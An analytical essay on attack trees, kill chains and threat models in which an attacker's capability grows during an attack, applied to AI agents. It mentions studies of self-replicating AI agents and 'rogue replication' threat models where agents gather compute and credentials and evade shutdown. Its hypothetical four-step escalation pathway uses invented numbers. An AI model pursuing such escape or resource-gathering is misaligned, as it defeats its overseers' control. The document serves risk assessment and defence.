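# Attack trees with fixed attackers and threat models in which the attacker's capability changes

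## Attack trees, kill chains and attackers whose capability changes

A threat model is an explicit account of who could cause a harm, by what steps, and with what means. Engineers write threat models to decide which defences a system needs, and AI evaluators write them to decide which abilities to test for. Two common forms are the attack tree, a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal into smaller goals, and the kill chain, a sequence of stages the attacker must complete. Both describe the steps in detail, but they usually describe the attacker much more briefly (a level of skill, a budget, a position inside or outside the target organisation). The analyst usually settles this description at the start and does not revisit it.

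Attackers can gain capabilities during an attack. An intruder who gets into one computer may find a password for three others, or money to buy better tools. Some threat models track these gains and adjust the odds of later steps accordingly, but most attack trees and kill chains leave them out. The same attacker and steps can therefore look harmless in one model and dangerous in another.

An attacker's capability is what it can do at a given moment with its skill and resources. Resources are things the attacker holds and can use: access to machines, credentials (passwords, keys and other proofs of identity), money, computing power ("compute") and, if the attacker is a program, running copies of itself. The state is the record, at one moment, of everything the attacker has gained or lost that affects what it can do next. It includes losses because defenders can take resources away, for example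 when an administrator changes a stolen password or shuts down the machine the intruder was working from.

In a fixed-attacker model, the analyst sets the attacker's capability at the start and it does not change. In a stateful model, each step can change the state, and the state affects the odds of later steps.

### Attack trees

The standard introductory example is a safe. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) puts the goal of opening the safe at the root of the tree, with four ways of reaching it below: picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting the safe open, or installing it badly so that it opens easily later. Any one of the four is enough, so the root is an OR node.

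Learning the combination breaks down further into finding it written down and getting it from the owner. One way to get it from the owner is to eavesdrop. The attacker must both listen in on a conversation and get the owner to say the combination during it, so eavesdropping is an AND node. The analyst keeps splitting goals until each piece is simple enough to judge on its own. A piece that the analyst does not split further is a basic step, or leaf.

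To reach a judgement from the tree, the analyst gives each leaf a value, such as a cost, a probability, or a plain "possible" or "impossible", and combines the values upwards to the root. In Schneier's method, the analyst also needs to know about the attacker, because skill, access, money and aversion to risk determine which branches deserve attention. A defender worried about organised crime has to consider expensive attacks by people willing to go to jail, while one worried about bored graduate students can usually ignore bribery and blackmail.

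The analyst thus applies a description of the attacker to a finished diagram. *Toward a Secure System Engineering Methodology* (Salter, Saydjari and colleagues, 1998) takes the same approach a year earlier. It first characterises possible adversaries by their resources, access and tolerance for risk, then lists the system's vulnerabilities and checks which of them match which adversary. Only attacks that fit an adversary's resources and objectives call for countermeasures. The adversary's resources are an input to this method, and the attack does not add to them.

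Schneier expects the values in a tree to change as attacks become easier and the analyst gets better information, and he recommends recalculating the tree when they do. But these updates happen between analyses, and the leaves keep their initial values throughout a single attack. If a thief empties one safe and spends the money on better tools for the next, the tree for the second safe will be wrong unless the analyst updates its assumptions about the thief.

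Schneier made attack trees popular but did not invent them. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013), a survey of more than thirty related methods, traces the idea to Weiss, who introduced "threat logic trees" in 1991. The root of Weiss's tree was obtaining administrator rights on a Unix computer. According to the survey, the name "attack tree" first appeared in the paper by Salter and colleagues. Weiss's diagrams closely resemble the fault trees that safety engineers had drawn since the 1960s, in which the root is an accident and the leaves are the part failures that could lead to it.

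The descent of attack trees from fault trees may partly explain why the attacker in these diagrams has a fixed capability. Safety engineers consider whether one failure will cause another, but a failed valve doesn't gain money or knowledge that would help cause the next failure. The leaves of an attack tree represent deliberate acts by someone with a purpose, so it is natural to ask whether each act leaves the attacker with more money or a better knowledge of the target.

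### Kill chains

The kill chain came to computer security from the United States military, whose targeting doctrine breaks an engagement into finding, fixing, tracking, targeting, engaging and assessing. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011) of the defence company Lockheed Martin, adapted it into a seven-stage chain that describes intrusions by advanced persistent threats. These are well-resourced, trained groups that pursue the same kind of target over several years.

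1. Reconnaissance: the attacker selects and researches a target.
2. Weaponisation: it packages its means of attack into something it can send.
3. Delivery: the package reaches the target's environment.
4. Exploitation: the attacker's code runs there.
5. Installation: the attacker secures a lasting foothold.
6. Command and control: the compromised machine opens a channel to a controller outside.
7. Actions on objectives: the attacker does what it came to do, most often taking data.

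The military term "kill chain" uses the word "chain" because a failure at any one stage interrupts the whole process. An attacker must complete all seven stages, so a defender needs to block only one. As an attack tree, a kill chain is a single AND node over seven sub-goals in a set order, with no alternatives shown.

Hutchins and colleagues treat attackers as able to learn. They describe three intrusion attempts by one group over seven months. In December the defenders block the delivery and discover a previously unknown exploit. In March the group reuses the exploit with a new package and a new delivery route, which get past the earlier detection. By June the defenders have protections in place from weaponisation through to command and control. Both sides adapt from one attempt to the next. Within a single attempt, the kill chain shows how far the attacker has progressed but has no way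 to represent an attacker whose capability has grown along the way.

In the seventh stage of the kill chain, intruders may want a compromised machine only as a hop point for attacking other machines in the same network. Such a machine is a resource in the sense defined above, and the attacker obtained it during the operation, but the chain ends there. An analyst who wants to follow the attacker further has to begin a second chain, and the framework has no rule for how much easier the second should be than the first.

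### Two meanings of "dynamic"

The term "dynamic attack tree" is misleading here, because "dynamic" refers to the order of the attack steps, not to changes in the attacker. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) calls a tree dynamic if it contains at least one sequential-AND node, whose sub-goals must succeed in order from left to right, and static if it contains only ordinary AND and OR nodes.

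The paper's own example shows how little this has to do with the attacker's capability. The goal is to pick a pocket, either by luck or by skill. The lucky thief has to be walking next to the victim when a traffic accident happens. This branch uses a sequential AND because an accident that comes before the thief arrives is no help. The skilled thief needs to be next to the victim and to have fast fingers. The paper treats fast fingers as an inherent gift that is always present, so their timing doesn't matter and an ordinary AND is enough. Skill is thus one more leaf in a dynamic tree, and nothing that happens to the thief improves it.

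The notation makes the same point. The authors attach a value to each basic step $a$ through a function

$$\alpha : \text{BAS} \to V,$$

where BAS is the set of basic steps and $V$ is the set of possible values, such as costs or probabilities. Each step gets one value, $\alpha(a)$, whether the tree is static or dynamic. For an attacker whose capability changes, the value would have to depend on the state $s$ as well, as in $\alpha(a, s)$: the chance of success at step $a$ for an attacker that holds what $s$ lists.

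The sequential node can represent one kind of gain in the attacker's capability. *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction*, a 2015 paper that adds this node to the formalism, motivates it with an attacker who must obtain ordinary user rights on a server before taking a further step that turns those rights into full control. The order matters because the first step yields access that the second requires. The gain is all-or-nothing, since the second step is impossible without user rights and has its usual value with them. The node cannot represent a gain that doubles the odds that a later step succeeds without being a condition for it.

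Kordy and colleagues sort their thirty-odd methods into "static" and "sequential" ones. The sequential class covers time, order and several kinds of dependency between actions, and some sequential methods let one event change the probability of another. Because the label alone doesn't show whether the value of a step can depend on how earlier steps turned out, this has to be checked for each method.

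### AI systems as attackers

An AI actor is an AI system that itself carries out the steps of an attack, whereas much of the discussion of AI and security concerns people who use AI systems for help. An AI actor may act on orders, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, lists criminal organisations, states, insiders and other AI systems among those who might give them. According to the agenda, most of the same defensive work would also help if a model began to attack with nobody directing it, and an AI agent deployed inside an organisation starts with access that an outside intruder would have to gain.

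An AI actor is hard to represent in a fixed-attacker model because the resources it gains can increase its own capability. A human intruder who takes over a powerful computer can rent it out or use it to guess passwords faster, but is still one person with the same hours in the day. An AI system runs on computing power, so with more of it the system can make more attempts, work on several targets at once, or start more copies of itself, each as skilled as the original. Credentials let it reach more machines, which can provide more computing power, so a single operation may repeat this cycle several times.

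Researchers have built small versions of this in closed test environments. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-spreading program whose language model runs on the machines it has taken over. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that extract credentials from a vulnerable server and install a working copy of a model on it. Self-copying programs are much older than these agents, and worms in the 2010s spread to hundreds of thousands of computers without a person directing each infection. But Guan and colleagues observe that each of those worms carried a fixed set of methods, and that patching the vulnerabilities those methods exploited was enough to stop it. Additional copies only made more attempts at the same few weaknesses.

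Several threat models now centre on gathering resources. According to Air and colleagues, the research organisation METR introduced one called "rogue replication" in 2024, for autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, defines a "power-seeking agent" as one that escapes its developer's control and accumulates compute, labour, finance, energy or physical infrastructure in ways that lead to significant harm. Both describe what an AI system might do if it tried. Air and colleagues distinguish this capability from propensity, which is whether a given system would try. The models compared here deal with capability.

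### A four-step example

A small example helps to compare the different kinds of model. An AI agent works towards a harmful act in four steps. In step A, it reaches a machine outside the environment where it started. In step B, it obtains credentials, and in step C, it obtains extra compute. Step D is the harmful act itself, which can stay unspecified.

| Step | What the agent does | Needed for the goal? | Chance of success per attempt | Difficulty (1 to 5) |
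|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reaches an outside machine | Yes | 0.6 | 2 |
| B | Obtains credentials | Yes | 0.5 | 2 |
| C | Obtains extra compute | No | 0.4 | 2 |
| D | Carries out the final step | Yes | 0.1 | 4 |

All these numbers are invented. They come from no measurement of any AI system, and they serve only to keep the arithmetic short.

The agent takes the steps in the order of the table and tries A, B and C once each. The chance given for a step is the chance that it succeeds if the agent reaches it. If A or B fails, the operation ends. C is a capability-building step, which means that it makes later steps easier but is not logically needed for the goal, so the agent can go on to D without it. The agent gets ten attempts at D if it succeeds at C, and one attempt if it skips C or fails at it. Only one attempt at D has to succeed.

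The ten attempts are assumed to be independent, so the chance of success stays at 0.1 after each failure. This assumption favors the attacker, because an agent that fails at D for lack of some piece of knowledge may well fail ten times for the same reason, and extra compute would then help it much less.

The last column is for a second description of the same pathway, which doesn't use probabilities. Each step has a difficulty from 1 to 5, and the attacker has a level on the same scale. A step's difficulty is the lowest level at which an attacker can be expected to manage it. The agent starts at level 3, and success at C raises it to level 4. C provides extra compute in both descriptions, which counts as nine more attempts in the first and one more level in the second.

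The probabilities and difficulty levels are separate measures, and neither can be calculated from the other. A, B and C all have difficulty 2 but different chances of success, and the scale does not require a step of difficulty 4 to succeed one time in ten. Each model uses the measure its method requires.

In this example's starting state, the agent has no outside machine, no credentials and only its initial compute. A adds the machine and B adds the credentials. The agent then reaches D in one of two states, with extra compute or without it.

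## How an attack tree reaches a verdict about an attacker

An analyst can use an attack tree to calculate a value for the attacker's goal, such as the price of the cheapest attack or the highest chance of success of any attack. The analyst can also use it to determine whether a particular attacker can reach the goal at all. Both results depend on which sets of basic steps are enough to reach the goal at the root.

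### Sets of steps that reach the goal

Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues define an attack as any set of basic steps, including sets that achieve nothing. In one of their examples, the attacker obtains a PIN code by either stealing a notebook (step $n$), or intercepting transactions (step $t$) and exploiting their weak encryption (step $p$). As a formula, the tree is OR($n$, AND($t$, $p$)).

The structure function $f(v, X)$ equals 1 if attack $X$ achieves the goal at node $v$, and 0 if it doesn't:

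$$f(v, X) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } v \text{ is an OR node and } f(u, X) = 1 \text{ for at least one child } u \\ 1 & \text{if } v \text{ is an AND node and } f(u, X) = 1 \text{ for every child } u \\ 1 & \text{if } v \text{ is a basic step and } v \in X \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An attack succeeds if the function equals 1 at the root. The attack $\{t\}$ fails because the AND node also requires $p$, and the OR node above it has no other child equal to 1. The attack $\{t, p\}$ succeeds, and so does every set that contains $n$. Five of the eight possible sets succeed, but most of them contain steps the attacker could have skipped. A minimal attack is a successful attack that fails if any one of its steps is removed. The PIN tree has two minimal attacks, $\{n\}$ and $\{t, p\}$.

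Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues define the meaning of a tree without ordered steps as its set of minimal attacks, which I write as $[T]$. This set determines which attacks succeed, because these trees are coherent, meaning that adding a step to a successful attack never makes it fail. An attack therefore succeeds exactly when it contains a minimal attack. Coherence is a strong assumption, since a real intruder's extra step may set off an alarm.

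### From the leaves to the root

The analyst now gives each basic step $a$ a value $\alpha(a)$. An attack gets its value from its steps, and the tree gets its value from its minimal attacks. For cost, required skill and probability, the definitions are:

$$\text{cost}(T) = \min_{M \in [T]} \sum_{a \in M} \alpha(a), \qquad \text{skill}(T) = \min_{M \in [T]} \max_{a \in M} \alpha(a), \qquad \text{prob}(T) = \max_{M \in [T]} \prod_{a \in M} \alpha(a)$$

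Costs add up because the attacker spends money at each step. *Attack Tree-based Threat Risk Analysis* (Ingoldsby, 2021) explains that an attacker can reuse a skill without depleting it, so an attack demands only as much skill as its hardest step. The formula for probability multiplies the probabilities of the steps, which is correct if each one is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded, or if the steps are independent.

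Listing all the minimal attacks can take a very long time. Ingoldsby gives the example of an AND node over five subtrees, each with 15 ways to succeed, which has $15^5 = 759{,}375$ combinations. He also knows of a real tree for critical infrastructure with tens of billions. The usual calculation avoids listing the attacks by working up from the leaves and combining values at each node.

| Measure | At an AND node | At an OR node |
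|---|---|---|
| Possible or impossible | Possible if every child is | Possible if any child is |
| Cost | Add | Take the smallest |
| Required skill | Take the largest | Take the smallest |
| Probability, attacker tries the best route | Multiply | Take the largest |
| Probability, attacker tries every route | Multiply | 1 minus the product of the chances of failure |

The rules in the first and second rows are Schneier's. In his safe example, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for \$20,000. If the owner pays that person enough to raise the bribe to \$80,000, the value at the root rises only to \$60,000, because threatening the person is now the cheapest option. Since the OR node takes the minimum, the result changes to the next-cheapest attack without further work by the analyst.

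The last two rows describe different behaviour by the attacker. In the PIN tree, the chance of success is 0.07 for the notebook, 0.95 for the interception and 0.01 for the encryption, so the second route has a chance of $0.95 \times 0.01 = 0.0095$. An attacker who tries only the better route succeeds with probability 0.07. An attacker who tries both, with independent results, succeeds with probability $1 - 0.93 \times 0.9905 \approx 0.079$. Ingoldsby objects to combining the routes' probabilities in this way. Engineers can do it for fault trees, where components fail at random, but he considers the leaves of an attack tree too interdependent. His objection seems right for many attacks, because a failed burglary puts the household on guard, and whatever made the first route fail may also make the second fail.

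Working upwards gives the same answer as the full list only if the operation used at AND nodes distributes over the one used at OR nodes, a condition Mauw and Oostdijk identified in *Foundations of Attack Trees*. For example, the tree AND($a$, OR($b$, $c$)) has the minimal attacks $\{a, b\}$ and $\{a, c\}$. The list gives the cost $\min(a + b, a + c)$, and the upward calculation gives $a + \min(b, c)$. These are equal because addition distributes over the minimum. The skill rule and the rule that multiplies and takes the largest also meet the condition.

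Some sensible questions don't meet the condition. To find the cost of defending against every attack, one might take the cheapest step to block in each attack and add up the costs. With blocking costs of 3 for $a$ and 2 each for $b$ and $c$, the list gives $2 + 2 = 4$. The upward calculation gives $\min(3, 2 + 2) = 3$, because blocking $a$ stops both attacks at once. The lower figure is the better guide here, but Mauw and Oostdijk argue that the two procedures answer different questions, and an analyst who mixes them up can't tell which question the number answers.

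### Steps that two branches share

The upward calculation also goes wrong when one step serves two branches. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues use the tree AND(OR($a$, $b$), OR($b$, $c$)), with costs of 3 for $a$, 2 for $b$ and 4 for $c$. Step $b$ satisfies both OR nodes, so the cheapest attack costs 2. The upward calculation gives 4 because it adds the cost of $b$ once for each OR node. At each node it uses only the values below that node, so it cannot account for both branches using the same step.

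Whether 4 is a mistake depends on what the diagram means. Mauw and Oostdijk treat an attack as a collection in which a step may occur more than once, so $b$ counts twice. This makes 4 correct if $b$ stands for bribing a guard and there are two guards, but 2 is correct if $b$ stands for stealing a key that opens both doors. *Beyond 2014* (Wideł, Audinot and colleagues, 2019) lists both readings as the classical interpretations of attack trees, so an analyst has to choose one before doing any arithmetic.

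The same problem affects probabilities. If $b$ succeeds half the time and is the best choice on both sides, the upward calculation gives 0.25, but the true chance is 0.5. *Quantitative Questions on Attack–Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and Schweitzer, 2012) therefore restricts the upward calculation of probability to trees whose actions are independent.

For trees with shared steps, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that finding a successful attack of the smallest size is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast on every such tree as it grows. Their method turns the tree into a binary decision diagram, which takes the basic steps in a fixed order, branches on whether the attacker has performed each one, and merges branches when the rest of the calculation is the same. Each step then appears at most once on any path, so it is never counted twice. The diagram can be exponentially large in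 the worst case but is usually compact in practice.

The skill rule is still correct when two branches share a leaf. If the three numbers in the tree above are skill levels, the upward calculation gives $\max(\min(3, 2), \min(2, 4)) = 2$. This is correct because the shared leaf is counted twice, but the larger of 2 and 2 is still 2.

### Pruning the tree for a given attacker

Ingoldsby uses capability-based pruning to decide whether a particular attacker can achieve the goal. The analyst estimates the attacker's capabilities, works out what each attack requires, and deletes every attack that requires more than the attacker has. If at least one attack remains, the attacker can achieve the goal.

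His example is a house that a burglar might enter through a door, a window, the garage, the chimney or a tunnel. A juvenile delinquent with \$50 and little technical skill can't dig the tunnel, so the analyst deletes it from the tree but keeps the broken window. Pruning the same tree for a better-funded burglar gives a different result.

Money is easy to measure, but measuring skill requires an invented scale. Ingoldsby suggests one from 1 to 100, on which someone with professional IT training scores between 30 and 40 and a world-class expert between 60 and 70. In practice, no one can do tasks rated above 70. He rates factoring a large cryptographic key at 70 or above, and expects the rating to fall to between 30 and 40 if quantum computers become easy to buy.

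The analyst can check skill leaf by leaf. An attack requires only as much skill as its hardest step, so an attacker is skilled enough for the attack exactly when they are skilled enough for every step. Deleting all leaves above the attacker's level therefore gives the same verdict as calculating the required skill at the root and comparing it with that level. A budget can't be checked this way, because an attacker with \$50 can afford either of two \$30 steps but not both. The analyst has to compare the budget with the total cost of the attack.

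Mauw and Oostdijk worked out when it is safe to delete a node whose value fails some test. One requirement is that if an AND combination passes the test, each of its parts must pass it too. "Costs at most \$50" meets this requirement, because no part costs more than the whole. Their counterexample applies the test "costs anything except 10" to a tree with three leaves that each cost 5. Two of the leaves sit under an intermediate AND node, which therefore costs 10 and is deleted. This leaves an attack with a single step, although the real attack has three steps, costs 15 and passes the test.

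Ingoldsby, whose company sells attack tree software, writes that it is not unusual for pruning to remove 75 percent of the hypothetical attacks. He gives no data for this, and the share must depend on how many far-fetched attacks the analyst drew. He acknowledges that pruning is all or nothing, so the delinquent will spend \$50 without hesitation but can't spend \$51, and that a small error in one rating can delete the attack that matters most. He then replaces the sharp limit with a curve for how willing an attacker is to spend each resource, but this profile still describes the attacker before the attack begins.

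### The four-step example as a tree

In the four-step example, the agent needs an outside machine (A), credentials (B) and the final step (D), while extra compute (C) is optional. An analyst can draw this pathway in three ways. The simplest tree leaves C out. Another requires C by putting it under the AND node with A, B and D. The third includes both versions as alternatives under an OR node.

| Tree | Probability, best route | Required skill | Attacker at level 3 |
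|---|---|---|---|
| AND(A, B, D) | $0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.03$ | 4 | Cannot reach the goal |
| AND(A, B, C, D) | $0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.012$ | 4 | Cannot reach the goal |
| OR(AND(A, B, D), AND(A, B, C, D)) | $\max(0.03, 0.012) = 0.03$ | 4 | Cannot reach the goal |

In the second tree, C is only one more step that can fail. Multiplying by its 0.4 chance of success cuts the result by more than half. The tree omits the benefit of C, nine more attempts at D, because D has a single value of 0.1 whether or not the agent has the extra compute.

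The last column comes from pruning. D has difficulty 4 and the agent starts at level 3, so the analyst deletes D. Every attack in all three trees needs D, so no attacks remain. The agent can manage A, B and C, which have difficulty 2, and one of them would raise it to level 4. But the analyst compares D only with the agent's starting level, so pruning doesn't account for that increase.

The same tree gives a 3 percent chance of success and a verdict that success is impossible. These results are consistent because the first assumes an attacker who can attempt D but usually fails, while the second assumes one who can't do D at all. An evaluator who reports only the pruned result is treating an unlikely attack as impossible, and needs a reason to believe that D is impossible for the attacker and not just hard.

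### Why a capability-building step drops out

C would disappear whatever numbers the example used, because its disappearance follows from the definition of a minimal attack.

A step $c$ is logically unnecessary if removing it never makes a successful attack fail, that is, if $f(X \setminus \{c\}) = 1$ whenever $f(X) = 1$ at the root. No minimal attack contains such a step. If a minimal attack $M$ contained $c$, the smaller attack $M \setminus \{c\}$ would also succeed, so $M$ would not be minimal.

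The value of the tree depends only on its minimal attacks, so $\alpha(c)$ does not affect it. The third tree in the table would keep its value of 0.03 whether C were certain, impossible, free or very expensive.

The probability that an attacker who tries every route succeeds needs a separate argument, because it counts all successful combinations of steps, not only the minimal ones. We can pair each set $X$ that lacks $c$ with the set $X \cup \{c\}$, and either both succeed or both fail. Their probabilities differ only in the factor for $c$, which is $1 - \alpha(c)$ for $X$ and $\alpha(c)$ for $X \cup \{c\}$. These factors add up to 1, so $c$ cancels out here too.

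The remaining option is to put $c$ under an AND node, which makes it necessary. If the node had probability $P$ before, it now has $P \cdot \alpha(c)$, which can't be larger than $P$ because $\alpha(c)$ is at most 1. Every probability rule used higher in the tree gives a lower or equal result when one of its inputs falls, so the root's probability can't rise either. Similarly, adding a step can't lower the total cost or the skill required for the hardest step. A capability-building step in an attack tree therefore has no effect or makes the attack look harder, even though an attacker would take it to make the attack easier.

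Mauw and Oostdijk's reading keeps attacks with superfluous steps, so the third tree still contains $\{A, B, C, D\}$ as an attack. This doesn't change the result. The longer attack is never cheaper, likelier or less demanding than the shorter one, so the OR node always has an option without C that is at least as good.

The two branches of the third tree share steps A, B and D, so the correct figure, with each step tried once, is still 0.03. An analyst who applies the every-route rule as though the branches were independent gets $1 - 0.97 \times 0.988 \approx 0.042$, which makes C look useful. The apparent gain comes from counting the shared steps twice rather than from compute, and it would appear even if C did nothing for the agent.

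The analyst can include C properly by splitting D into two leaves, "carry out the final step with the initial compute" and "carry out the final step with extra compute", and giving the second leaf a higher chance of success. C is then logically necessary for the second leaf and stays in a minimal attack. The proof still holds because the new tree describes a different set of steps. This works reasonably well when one gain affects one step. But if three separate gains could each make a step easier, the analyst may need eight copies of that step, one for each combination of gains, and must know about every gain in advance.

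An analyst can't tell from the tree alone that such a copy is missing. In *On the Meaning and Purpose of Attack Trees*, Mantel and Probst criticise the standard definitions for describing which actions the attacker performs without connecting them properly to the goal at the root. A step counts as necessary because the analyst drew it under an AND node, and there is no model of the system to check this against. Mantel and Probst add one, in which an action can change the attacker's own state, for example when the attacker learns a secret, and use it to decide whether a sequence of actions has achieved the goal. They are concerned with what counts as success, while C raises the question of how likely success is, but in both cases the missing information is what the attacker holds after each action.

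### What the fixed attacker buys

Leaving out what the attacker gains from earlier steps keeps the number of inputs small. For the four steps of the example, the analyst supplies four probabilities. If the chance of each step could depend on which of the other three had succeeded, the analyst would need $4 \times 2^3 = 32$. For twenty steps, the number would rise from 20 to about 10.5 million. Most of those dependencies would be irrelevant in any real attack, but someone would have to decide which ones. Many of the inputs are expert ratings rather than measurements, and an expert who can say roughly how hard a step is may not know how much easier it becomes after another step succeeds.

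The calculation is also fast because it needs few inputs. In a tree without shared steps, the running time grows in proportion to the number of nodes and connections. An analyst can change one value and see the effect at once, or prune the same tree for a dozen attackers in turn.

A fixed attacker also lets analysts reuse each other's work. In Schneier's example, once somebody has built an attack tree for PGP, an email encryption program, others can attach it to a larger tree whose goal is to read messages on a computer, using only the value at the PGP tree's root. This works because the attacker enters the PGP subtree with the same capability whatever happened in other branches. If success in another branch had given the attacker better tools, the stored value might be wrong, and the analyst would have to recalculate it from the subtree.

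Finally, other people can check the result. A reader who doubts the figure of 0.03 has to check only three numbers and one multiplication, and can say which number is wrong. The verdict at level 3 is even easier to check, because it changes only if D's difficulty is below 4 or the agent's level is above 3, and the reader can check both against evidence. However, the tree has no entry for whether the agent would still be at level 3 when it reached D.

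## How kill chains are used to evaluate AI systems

An analyst who draws an attack tree usually has to estimate the values at its leaves. If an AI system might carry out the attack or help with it, an evaluator can replace some of these estimates with test results, by giving the system a task that resembles one stage of an attack and counting how often it succeeds. Kill chains suit this work because most attacks go through the same few stages, so one set of tests can serve for many targets. The evaluator still has to work out what the results for separate stages imply about a whole attack.

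### The stages that cost an attacker most

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that the main danger of AI in this field is likely to come from cheaper attacks. Finding an unknown vulnerability can take an expert months, and such costs have kept complex attacks out of reach for all but well-funded groups. The paper proposes tracking these costs as statisticians track inflation, by repeatedly pricing the same set of typical attacks as models improve.

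"A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI" draws on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's threat intelligence team, and on data about ordinary breaches. From these it selects seven representative attack chains, favouring attacks that are common, severe and likely to benefit from AI. The seven are phishing, malware, denial of service, interception of communications, attacks on previously unknown vulnerabilities, and two kinds of attack on websites. It then maps them onto the seven stages of Lockheed Martin's kill chain.

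Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for bottlenecks, the stages that most limit the attacker. Besides the breach data, they used a survey of ten offensive security experts at Google, who estimated the days of work and direct expenses needed to repeat each stage of thirteen famous attacks. The researchers converted the days into dollars and counted any stage that made up at least 10 percent of an attack's total cost as a bottleneck.

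| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Weaponisation | 9 | 36% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 18% |

The cost of an attack is the sum of the costs of its stages, so these shares show where help from an AI system would reduce the total most. Halving the cost of weaponisation would reduce the cost of the average attack by 18 percent, while eliminating the cost of installation would reduce it by only 3 percent.

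For every stage, the experts in the survey had to imagine an attacker of median skill among Google's own security experts, working without AI tools, so that their estimates would be comparable whoever had carried out the original attack. They also knew what the real attackers had achieved at each stage, so their estimates for later stages could take earlier results into account, but the imagined attacker's skill stayed the same throughout.

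Rodriguez and colleagues used 50 challenges from the company Pattern Labs, each requiring a model to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a system or evading its defences. The challenges were private, so the model was unlikely to have been trained on them. Gemini 2.0 Flash experimental could run up to 30 commands per challenge and solved 11: both of the trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 of medium difficulty and 1 of 12 hard ones. Its success rate was highest for operational security, which includes avoiding detection, at 40 percent, and lowest for exploiting vulnerabilities, at about 6 percent. It often made small syntax errors, which are damaging in a long task, or kept trying variations of one generic approach.

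Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the AI systems of the time mainly gave attackers more speed and scale, not breakthrough abilities. The score is now a historical record of one model from the start of 2025. The conclusion is also less reassuring if an attacker can try a step many times. In the four-step example, making ten attempts at the final step instead of one raises its chance of success from 0.1 to $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$, even though the agent is no better at the step than before.

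### A probability for every tactic

The DeepMind team planned to combine its results into one cost score per model, but instead published solve rates by difficulty and skill and a chart of likely savings by stage. Murray, Quarks and colleagues do combine the stages in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (December 2025). They estimate the expected yearly damage from nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each kind, they multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each attacker makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.

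Murray and colleagues considered attack trees for the third factor but rejected them, judging that trees work at the wrong level of abstraction for the purpose. A tree describes one specific network, and AI may help attackers more against some networks than others. There is almost no data on success rates at that level of detail. Experts would also have to supply a very large number of estimates, and even more if the chance of success at one step depended on other steps.

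They used MITRE ATT&CK instead, a public catalogue of what real attackers have done. It sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics, which are goals such as Initial Access, Credential Access and Lateral Movement (moving from one machine to others), and lists specific techniques under each. For each scenario, the authors kept only the tactics whose failure would make the whole attack fail. They then wrote the chance of success as a product of conditional probabilities:

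$$P(s) = \prod_i P(s_i \mid s_1, \ldots, s_{i-1})$$

Here $s$ is the success of the attack and $s_i$ is the success of tactic $i$. Each factor is the probability that one tactic succeeds given that all the tactics before it in the list succeeded. Where several techniques are alternatives, the probability of success depends on whether the attacker can try all of them or only one, much like the two probability rules for OR nodes in an attack tree.

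To fill in the factors, they first estimated a baseline without AI from incident data and case studies. They then chose tasks of increasing difficulty from two sets of hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench, and asked experts how likely each tactic would be to succeed if the attacker had an AI system that could solve tasks up to that level. Nine of the 43 experts they approached took part, giving estimates in two rounds with a discussion in between. The scenario of ransomware against small companies alone required 50 estimates from each expert, so for the other eight scenarios a language model was prompted to answer as five imaginary experts, and one human expert looked for implausible answers.

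In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of October 2025 raised the expected damage above the baseline, with the largest increase for phishing by amateurs. A system able to solve all the tasks in the two sets would raise it further. None of the four factors accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios. In the other two scenarios, the expected damage fell. The paper attributes this partly to the simulated experts' tendency to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline's.

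These results are tentative, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. On the one scenario that both groups assessed, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimates. The "current" estimates are also based on AI systems that are now dated. Murray and colleagues note that GPT-4o solved 12.5 percent of the Cybench tasks in May 2024, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55 percent the following year.

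Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't capture capability-building steps, and this omission matters more here than the age of its numbers. In some scenarios they also set Resource Development, the tactic in which an attacker prepares what the operation needs, to 100 percent, because the attack would not start without it and they expect better preparation to raise the estimates for later tactics.

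The four-step example shows how much this asks of the expert. Extra compute (C) would drop out of the list, leaving outside access (A), credentials (B) and the final step (D). An expert who remembers that the agent may have obtained extra compute by the time it reaches D would average over the two cases:

$$P(D \mid A, B) = 0.4 \times 0.65 + 0.6 \times 0.1 \approx 0.32$$

The product is then $0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.32 \approx 0.096$. An expert who pictures the agent as it was at the start would answer 0.1 for D, and the product would be 0.03. Either estimate can be used in the formula, and a reader who sees only the estimate for D can't tell whether the expert thought about compute.

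A further simplification makes this kind of slip more likely. Murray and colleagues ask experts to assume only that the previous tactic succeeded, not all the earlier ones. This gives the same result if success at one tactic guarantees success at every tactic before it, as in a strict chain. But they also allow the probabilities to be multiplied in a different order from the attack, and an expert who is told about one earlier success may not think of everything else the attacker has by then.

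### Scoring the parts separately

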